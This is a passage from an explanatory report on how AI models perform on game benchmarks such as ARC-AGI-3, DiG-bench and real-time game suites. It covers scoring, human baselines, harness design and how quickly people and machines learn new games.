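François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and the scoring follows from that. It compares the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline for the same level:

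level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore scores 25% for the level. The maximum is 115% according to the technical report's text and ARC Prize's current scoring guide, although the report's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. Only moves count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

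Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

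The weights add up to 15, so this AI scores 4.15/15, or about 28%, even though it completed four of the five levels. If it had played those four levels at human pace, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. That is also the most any player can score without finishing the last level, because a second cap prevents quick play on early levels from making up for missing a later one. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

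### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play for 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had no special training and got one attempt at each game. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives it as 458. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

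About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can complete them all. According to ARC Prize's data, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l completed it, while only two of 14 completed bp35. OpenAI has estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

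The human baseline was originally the second-best player's number of moves on each level. But on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that number impossible to match, no matter how well the player did afterwards. On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation replaced it with the median among people who completed the level and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. When the number of these players is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

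ARC Prize launched the benchmark by contrasting humans' 100% with AI scores below 1%. In *momom2's Shortform*, a pseudonymous critic calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. The criticism of the headline comparison is fair. The human figure is the share of games that at least one person could complete, while the AI figure is an average that penalises every wasted move, and the average person would score far below 100% on that measure. But the scoring didn't create the gap. A model that completed every level with the maximum number of moves would still score 4%, so models below 1% must have left most levels unfinished.

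### How earlier models went wrong

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the models ARC Prize tested in March 2026. Two later models scored lower. GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these two models' replays on the public games, along with their written reasoning. Coding agents compared each attempt with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

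Most often, the models identified what a control did without working out its purpose. By its sixth step in cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout. Gemini 3.6 Flash had relied on its knowledge of famous games to get through the opening of *Pokémon Red*, but such knowledge hindered GPT-5.5 here.

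Completing a level could reinforce a mistaken idea of the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run ended.

The two models had nearly opposite weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect but kept considering whether the game was like *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* or the Tower of Hanoi.

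### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores began to rise quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record of only 1.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model at 30.2%, with five public games completed that no model had beaten before. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from the table in ARC Prize's *Results*:

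| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | official |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | official |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | not labelled |
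| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | not labelled |

The November figures probably come from the Provider Adapter harness. The table lists one score per model and doesn't specify the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, not the 62.7% Astra scored with the Standard harness.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are far behind. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Their size may be part of the reason. The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for larger open models such as Kimi K3, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scored only 2.8%. A high score on still puzzles doesn't mean a model will do well at these games. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which the model infers a rule from a few worked examples, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%.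 On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%.

Developers are also trying to get more out of small open models. The leading entry in ARC Prize's competition in June, described in ARC Prize (2026), ran a model with 27 billion weights and let it write Python code to study each game. Tufa Labs, which developed the entry, found that giving the model hand-made tools lowered its performance.

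### What the harness lets a model remember

Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol reason privately before they answer. In July, OpenAI looked into why Sol was doing so badly and found that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them, Sol had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 grids at most, and a single level can take more moves than that.

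OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises older parts of the conversation instead of losing them. Sol also wrote only a sixth as much text. The harness had been discarding GPT-5.5's reasoning too, which may explain some of that model's indecision.

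OpenAI's result led to headlines that Sol had beaten Opus 5, but Sol's 38.3% was on the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% was on the semi-private ones. The difference is hard to correct for because the technical report describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

ARC Prize kept its harness minimal because people can build much of their own understanding of the games into a harness. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game and left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer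 can use, provided that testers state the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now has two harnesses, neither of which explains the games. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction for long conversations.

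GPT-6 Astra gained far more from memory than from extra reasoning. Under the Standard harness, going from no reasoning effort to the maximum raised its score from 35.2% to 62.7%. Under the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run. TNW corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the closer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

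The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of the two for judging whether a model can work out unknown rules. It supplies no information about the game, and human players don't forget the reason for each move as soon as they make it. The Standard score also measures how well a model can write down everything it will need later. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should be able to do that too, but Astra often failed to do so.

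### How GPT-6 Astra plays

Astra's notes show how it keeps track of a game. In s5i5, where the player clicks on controls to lengthen and shorten coloured mechanisms, Astra refers to each mechanism by its colour number. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another note lists the coordinates of the control for each operation. In another game, wa30, Astra recorded the turn number and its position, and noted that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

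ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand and reports that other models do something similar, though less precisely. Each note reduces thousands of cells to the few facts that matter for the next decision. Once the rules are in this form, Astra can also work through a sequence of moves in its reasoning before making any of them, and that work doesn't count toward its score. Opus 4.7 had also seen what the controls did in cd82, but had not turned this into rules it could plan with.

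In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

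With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so Astra was being compared with fairly successful players. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could complete the games. Astra was also far more sample-efficient than older systems such as Agent57, which needed years of play on some games.

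Astra is much less efficient by other measures. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A person also has to plan ahead in their head, within a session of limited length, while a model can write out as much reasoning as its budget allows. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but the score doesn't measure how much thinking Astra did between moves.

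### DiG-bench: finding the rules and using them

A model may fail at ARC-AGI-3 because it can't discover the rules, or because it misreads the grid or plans badly. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to test rule discovery separately with *DiG-bench*, released that August. Its 70 games use short strings of text, usually on one line, which language models should find easier to read than a large grid. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player isn't told the rules or the goal. Many of the games have a "creative mode" where the player can experiment without using up the level's limited steps, and the score doesn't penalise exploration.

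In one game, the player has learned that activating an "n" builds a bridge over a barrier. In the third level, the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. The player experiments in creative mode and finds that standing on a "~" triples the effect. Back in the level, the player carries the "~" to the barrier and stands on it to build a bridge long enough to cross. Other games have stranger rules. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, liars start telling the truth when honest characters outnumber them.

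Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, and it won 69. In the game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using creative mode. Gemini could evidently play these games once it knew the rules and winning conditions, so its main difficulty was discovering them.

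The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games without being given the rules, and the weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard AI models found them. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 469* that only Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 won any games in the hardest tier, each winning about 20%. Most models played each game only once, so small differences between models mean little.

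More elaborate harnesses did not help on the hardest games. Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, did no better with Opus 5 than the basic harness. The basic harness already preserved the models' reasoning between moves where the provider allowed it, so a more elaborate one had less to add than on ARC-AGI-3.

Battleday and colleagues also wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of these versions in a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. The researchers take this as a sign that much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from visual perception and spatial reasoning. That is plausible, but the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and Gemini played them in a different harness.

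At least one person won each DiG-bench game on a first attempt. Many of these players were puzzle enthusiasts, and some played for more than an hour. Battleday and colleagues did not measure how a typical person would do. "Human level" here means that somebody solved each game, though no one person necessarily solved them all. That is a weaker condition than ARC Prize's, which requires two people out of about ten to succeed.

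The published tests ended on 11 August, before OpenAI released GPT-6, so they don't cover the models that have since completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3. Clark guessed that AI would match people on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. ARC-AGI-3 scores more than doubled in the six weeks after Opus 5 came out, even under the Standard harness, so that could happen sooner.

### New games, familiar kinds of game

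A model that solves a game it has never seen may still have trained on many games like it. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks. In one test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the numbers in a grid represented, although nobody had told it which number meant which colour. Keeping the games private stops a developer from training on the exact test, but not from generating and training on thousands of similar games. Battleday and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results. Companies now train models on so many kinds of interactive tasks that many short games may lie between tasks the models have already practised.

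The jump in scores between March and September could therefore reflect a better general ability to learn, much more practice at this kind of learning, or both. AdA learned to experiment through such practice, but ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because its hidden rules take many forms and the player must also discover the goal.

ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system had general intelligence, and it has not claimed that Astra has it. It describes its games as having a "tightly bounded scope and format". They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and one careful experiment can settle a question. They are also closed-ended, with a fixed goal for each level. The next level appears when the player reaches that goal, which confirms that the player did something right. The games are turn-based, so a model can spend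 several minutes on a move without anything happening to it.

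## Acting while the game keeps running

Unlike ARC-AGI-3 or the paused *Portal* run, most action games keep running while the model chooses a move. By the time the game carries out that move, it may no longer be the right one.

Suppose a ball crosses the screen in two seconds and the model takes ten seconds to answer. The model correctly computes from the first frame that the bat should go left, but when the bat moves, the ball has been gone for eight seconds. If the game pauses while the model computes, the same answer works. Slowing the game enough also helps. At a quarter of normal speed, the ball takes eight seconds to cross, so the answer still comes too late. At a sixteenth, the ball has covered 31% of the screen when the answer arrives, and at a sixty-fourth, only 8%.

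Delays of under a second can also be fatal. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures "action age", the time between the observation and the moment the chosen action takes effect. In one of its games of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 milliseconds to answer. The model chose a left turn, which was safe in the frame it saw. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved further down, and the turn led it into a deadly obstacle.

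### One hundred minigames at different speeds

A model may do badly in a live game because it is too slow or because it is bad at the game. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tries to separate the two using 100 minigames that require timely reactions, built by coding agents that all ran GPT-6 Astra. In one game, the player types a code on an on-screen keyboard while the keys drift and rotate. Other agents audited each game and looked for loopholes, such as a brake that would let a slow player stop the motion. The builder also had to supply a solution that used the game's internal data, to prove that the game could be won.

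Each minigame can run live, in slow motion, or paused until the model acts. The layout, difficulty, controls and test for success stay the same, and the model computes at its usual speed. If a model fails a game live but passes it in slow motion, it must have been capable of the task and short of time. Astra's pass rates at the hardest difficulty were:

| Condition | Low reasoning effort | Extra-high reasoning effort |
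|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| Slowed 64 times | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |
| Live, allowed to write code | 14% | 31% |

At extra-high effort, Astra passed 17% of the games when they ran at a quarter of normal speed and 48% at a sixteenth. More reasoning added 15 points in slow motion but only one point in live play, because the extra thinking used up playing time.

The slow-motion results are the cleanest evidence about speed, because pausing also changes the model's input. In paused mode the model receives three to six frames from a short stretch of play, which show how things are moving, whereas in live play it gets a single screenshot. The extra frames may explain part of the rise from 57% to 75%. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest a different reason, that some tasks stay hard as long as anything is moving.

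They also made a version of each minigame that doesn't require quick reactions. For example, the keyboard stays still while the player decides. Astra passed 66% of these, which again shows that it can do the underlying tasks far better than its live score indicates.

Astra failed a quarter of the tasks even with the game paused. Aggarwal and Welleck studied such failures mainly with GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model that passed 6% of games live and 30% paused, averaged over all five difficulty levels. Luna's paused score fell from 56% on games that needed one of four capabilities, such as planning or understanding a 3D scene, to 23% on games that needed all four. Luna also had trouble working out unfamiliar controls. When the researchers supplied the rules of games that otherwise required exploration, its live score on them rose from 11% to 16%. Astra's remaining failures may have similar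 causes, but the experiments on Luna can't establish that.

One of the two researchers played 20 of the hardest games live, each for the first time, and won nine (45%). That is five times Astra's live score but well below the 75% Astra scored with pauses. The comparison is rough because it covers only one person and 20 games.

### Strong models and fast models

Pan and colleagues found a similar reversal with 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which scores a list of possible moves instead of writing out an answer. When the games paused for each answer, Sol did better in five of the six kinds. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

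Jev's score is still poor, and it too did worse in five of the six games when the game kept running than when it was paused. Speed alone didn't give other models high scores either. The fastest answered in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.4, while the best took 0.8 seconds and averaged 16.6.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models with 27 people on *Realtime-Bench*, a separate benchmark of 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 32%. People acted every 0.9 seconds on average, and the models every 3 to 11 seconds. On the web tasks, which included bidding in auctions and booking seats, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules. A time limit can therefore favour the model if reading takes up most of the time.

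Networks trained specifically for games can be much quicker. The policy in *Pixels to Play* (2025) makes 20 decisions a second on one graphics card. But a fast network's published score may still come from a paused game. Magne and colleagues paused the game while NitroGen made each prediction. They had first checked, by replaying human input, that frequent pauses did not affect the game's physics.

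### Queuing actions in advance

One way to cope with a slow model is to have it plan further ahead. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, keep a queue of actions that the game carries out while the model works on the next batch. If the model takes *L* seconds to answer, the queue must hold at least *L* seconds of actions when it starts, and each answer must add at least *L* seconds more:

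planning horizon ≥ 2*L*

A model that needs three seconds to think must therefore plan at least six seconds ahead. A longer queue gives it more time, but it can't respond to an enemy that appears in the meantime until the queued actions have run.

Qiu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on 31 tasks from the browser-game benchmark GameWorld. When each answer supplied three seconds of actions, the queue was empty more than half the time and the model made 21.8% progress. With six seconds, it made 26.5%, slightly more than the 25.0% from an ordinary setup without a queue.

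They also trained a model with only 2 billion weights on 395 other browser games to play through the queue. It matched the larger model's 21.8% at the three-second setting. The smaller model was better at platform and running games, but it made only 24% progress on puzzles, compared with 46% for the larger model.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Another remedy is to divide the work. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol coach Jev between games. Sol studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives from saved positions with the game paused, and wrote short rules, such as releasing the jump button before starting another jump. Jev then played on its own with these rules in its instructions. New rules replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's score on separate validation tasks.

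After two rounds, Jev's average on held-out tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six kinds of game. The practice seems to have been essential. When Sol wrote advice from the recorded failures alone, Jev's average after one round was 13.1, no better than before, while the full method reached 19.4. The finished rules also raised the average scores of three other models.

A planner can also steer the agent during play. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) couples a slow model that deliberates about once a second with a fast one that acts about 15 times a second. A learned connection passes the slow model's internal numbers directly to the fast model, which saves the time that most such pairs spend writing and reading the slow model's conclusion as text.

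*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a multiplayer shooter that keeps running while they compute. Delay lowered every model's performance in cooperative play. Central control of the team and more elaborate agent software could improve coordination or reasoning, but the added delay could cancel the benefit.

### Letting the model write its own reflexes

The fast part can also be an ordinary program that the slow model writes. *Cultivating Game Sense for Yourself* (2025) describes an early version, in which a vision-language model develops small modules for shooting and combat and calls them during play. Astra did something similar when Aggarwal and Welleck allowed it to write code. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that recognised the keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Writing code raised Astra's live score by 22 points, but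 raised its score on the versions that needed no quick reactions by only 8, so most of the benefit came from speed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea in *AutoPILOT*. On each call, the model can send one action, send a fixed sequence of actions, or start a short Python program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds for up to two minutes. The program returns control to the model when it finishes or reaches a situation it wasn't written for, and the harness stops it if the scene changes abruptly. In the shooting game *Praxis Fighter X*, GPT-6.1 Sol lost three times, then wrote a program that located its ship by its blue hull and the bullets by their red and magenta colors. The program dodged while firing and won within a minute and a half of the start.

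Zhao and colleagues compared AutoPILOT with VISTA, a harness that allows one action per model call, on GameWorld and on their own set of 120 browser games, AFK-Bench. Both harnesses used GPT-6.1 Sol:

| Benchmark and harness | Tasks completed, paused | Tasks completed, live |
|---|---|---|
| AFK-Bench, VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| AFK-Bench, AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |
| GameWorld, VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
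| GameWorld, AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

The GameWorld result is better evidence about the effect of delay, because the two harnesses performed about equally well when the game paused for the model. On AFK-Bench, AutoPILOT also benefited from taking more actions within the limit of 100 model calls. VISTA had run out of calls in 208 of its 222 live failures. Tripling the limit raised VISTA's live score from 37.5% to 55.0% in one set of runs, but AutoPILOT scored 69.2% with the original limit.

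Restarts account for much of the success in the 40 AFK-Bench games where an idle player soon loses. On the first attempt, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of these and VISTA 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2% and VISTA 15.8%. AutoPILOT needed about two model calls per attempt, so it could lose, revise its program and try again many times.

Qiu and colleagues go further and have the model do all its reasoning between attempts. Qwen3.8-27B writes a program, which plays for up to a minute without help from the model. The model then studies the recording and revises the code. It gets at most eight attempts. In *Edge Surf*, where the target was 800 points, its first program scored 751 and its second 893.

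Across all 170 GameWorld tasks, these programs averaged 47.8% progress, against 30.9% for the small trained model playing directly. That comparison favours the programs because a much larger model wrote them and only the best of their tries counted. When Qwen3.8-27B both wrote programs and played directly on the same 31 tasks, its programs made 32.3% progress and its direct play 26.5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 percentage points, so the true gain could be zero.

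Code had a clear practical advantage over further training on one game. In *Stack*, where the player drops moving blocks onto a tower, specialised training raised the small model's average tower height from 1.75 layers to only 3.25 out of 30.

### Is slowness a limit on intelligence?

Much of the evidence suggests that hardware and interfaces limit real-time play. With the same weights, Astra passed 9% of the minigames in one test and 75% in another. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on GameWorld fell by 41 points if it could take only one action per call, but by 3 points if it could delegate to programs. Engineering can also speed up the models themselves. *Lumine* (2025), an agent for open-world games such as *Genshin Impact*, reached real-time play by generating text faster and grouping actions into short batches.

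On the other view, deciding how long to think is part of playing well. Tang and colleagues tested this with a clock that charges for words instead of seconds. Every 64 tokens a model generates, including its private reasoning, move the game on by one second, however fast or slow the computer is:

delay in seconds = tokens generated / 64

At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks with the game paused, 14% live and 30% on the token clock. The token clock removes the effect of slow servers, but the score was still 40 points lower than with the game paused. At low effort the model completed 44% on the token clock, so at high effort it was thinking for longer than the tasks allowed. In a board game with a ten-second limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds on its first move because it kept rechecking the coordinates.

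The rate of 64 tokens a second is an assumption about hardware, and a faster machine would allow more thought each second. But quick models also mistime their actions. Tang and colleagues found that the models with no adjustable reasoning effort hardly ever failed by thinking too long. In 26% of their failures, they acted when they should have waited, or the reverse, which was about twice the share for the other models.

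Good prediction can make up for a long delay. In a simulated version of *Stack*, a hand-coded program completed the tower in 14 of 16 games even though each of its decisions took effect three seconds late. This worked because the blocks move predictably. Planning can't fully replace a quick response when an opponent changes direction.

Hardware and interfaces probably explain most of the performance that the strongest models lose when a game no longer pauses between their actions. They explain less of AutoPILOT's 11.7% on first attempts, because its programs already acted several times a second. Those programs became good after the model had observed earlier ones fail, which is acceptable in a browser game but not in driving, where the first failure may be a crash.

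## The range of games people play, and how fast they learn them

AutoPILOT often needed many restarts to win a browser game. People also lose at first at unfamiliar games, but they usually improve with little practice, and they can do this across many kinds of game.

### Minutes of play against weeks

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited 127 people online and gave each person one of four Atari games, always one they had never played. The researchers told them only that the arrow keys and space bar worked, and promised a bonus for high scores. People scored above random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes they reached the level of DeepMind's human tester in three of the games and were approaching it in the fourth, Amidar. The learning curves slightly overstate people's performance relative to the tester's, because each point is the best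 score a player had achieved so far, while the tester's score is an average.

An improved version of DQN eventually beats people at two of these games, but it takes far longer to get there. The original DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, and the console shows 60 frames a second:

200,000,000 frames ÷ 60 ≈ 3.33 million seconds

3.33 million seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 926 hours

That is nearly 39 days of play without a break. Fifteen minutes is 54,000 frames, so DQN had about 3,700 times as much practice at each game as these people, and over 460 times as much as the tester, who practised for two hours. In all four games, people needed only a few minutes to beat the score that the improved version reached after 25 million frames, or about 116 hours. The largest Atari training runs used 100 billion frames. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* puts that at 52.7 years of continuous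 play, longer than Atari games had existed when the review came out.

### The Frostbite challenge

One of the four games, Frostbite, was already a well-known test case. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) had proposed it as a challenge for AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Once the igloo is finished, the player has to get inside before time runs out. The player dies if they fall into the water or run into a bear.

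After its 926 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score. Later variants reached up to 96%, but they also learned slowly. One that finished at 83% had reached only 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. After two hours, which is how long the tester practiced, it was below 3.5%, while random play gets about 1.5%.

Two of the researchers tried the game. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then practised for no more than 20 minutes. Their best sessions scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. These were single sessions by two people with a professional interest in the game, so they show what a person can do rather than what is typical. The larger experiment of 2017 found that people outside the research team learned about as quickly.

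The challenge also involves flexibility. Lake and colleagues imagine playing Frostbite with new goals, such as getting the lowest possible score, finishing each level at the last possible moment, or beating a friend by just a little so as not to embarrass them. A person who knows the game can try any of these right away, while DQN would need new rewards and more training for each one. This part of the challenge looks less daunting now that agents such as SIMA 2 accept goals in ordinary words, although they may not achieve them.

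### What people bring to a new game

Tsividis and colleagues tested whether people learn Frostbite quickly because they know what fish, birds and igloos are. Blurring the animals into plain blobs made no significant difference. People averaged 417 points in their first game with the blurred version and 356 with the normal one. Knowledge of real birds may not help much anyway, because the birds in Frostbite push the player around and real birds are too light to do that.

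Information about the rules helped much more. People who first read the game's original instruction manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, and those who first watched a decent player for about a minute and a half averaged 1,144. People without such help needed about five minutes of play to reach around 1,000. Those who watched could have copied the player's moves, but the manual mostly describes the objects and the goal. The researchers suggest that people use this information to build a model of how the game works and then plan with it.

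The blurred version still had clear platforms and distinct objects. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed a game's graphics more drastically, so that players could not rely on their usual assumptions. In one comparison, the time people needed to finish the game rose from 2 minutes to more than 20. The assumptions that mattered most were very general, such as that objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike. The two experiments are compatible, because new players save a lot of time by expecting a world made of objects but little by knowing about birds.

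*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that starts with expectations of this kind. EMPA treats a game as a set of objects that interact according to rules, infers the rules during play, and writes them as a program that it uses for planning. On a large suite of video games, it learned about as fast as people did. So a machine can learn at human speed if it begins with suitable assumptions. But EMPA's designers chose those assumptions, and its speed may not carry over to games with other kinds of rules.

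### Machines with little practice

Neural networks with no prior training also learn much faster now. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or about an hour and 51 minutes, close to the tester's two hours. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, beat the tester's score on the median game after this much play. DQN's 926 hours therefore reflected its method more than any limit on neural networks. The 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, though.

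Hours are a crude measure of experience, because much of a session may have nothing to do with the rule a player is trying to learn. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (November 2026) instead counts each time a rule operates as one exposure. It labels 69 of these rules, which it calls "mechanics", in 20 public ARC-AGI-3 games. A mechanic describes how an action or interaction changes part of the game. For example, a tile may rotate whatever lands on it.

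The researchers ran a small network, already trained on other games, through recordings of people playing a new one. At every step the network predicted the next frame, then adjusted its weights when it received the real one. The researchers scored only the cells that a mechanic changed, because a network that always predicted no change would get 98.8% of cells right. They counted a mechanic as learned once the network got at least 80% of those changed cells right and stayed at or above that level until the end of the recording.

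The network learned about four in five of the 69 mechanics, and it learned half of the 69 within about 80 exposures each. With its weights frozen, it learned only one in seven. Its learning was very fast compared with that of DreamerV3, which needs many thousands of steps or more in each game. It still seems slow compared with a person's, since a person would rarely have to press a key dozens of times to find out what it does.

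Some of what the network learned was general. After 10 to 19 exposures to what a key did, it was about 80% accurate on new cases in the first level. But after learning how an object moved, it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall in its way.

Better prediction also improved play surprisingly little. When the researchers attached the network to a simple exploring program, the program's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.15% to 0.46%. Even with perfect predictions, it would have scored only 1.39%. The program looked for new situations without working out the game's goal, and knowing what every button does doesn't necessarily reveal how to win.

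Epoch AI's work on *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, offers the most direct comparison of how people and recent models learn a long game. A practised player needs two to four hours to play the 21-objective part that Epoch AI uses. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models explored too little. Players choose a deck of cards before each game, and the choice can double the highest possible score, yet some models used one type of deck for all their practice games.

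Epoch AI then recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and gave them nearly the same information as the models and a similar text interface. People and models could play up to ten times, and only the better of the last two games counted. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. Astra and the best human player had both found a card that let them avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it.

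A model can score well because it was good at the game from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing its score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In July, practice made no difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other frontier models two or three more. These models can now improve at an unfamiliar game by playing it and keeping notes.

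### Is pretraining a fair counterpart to human experience?

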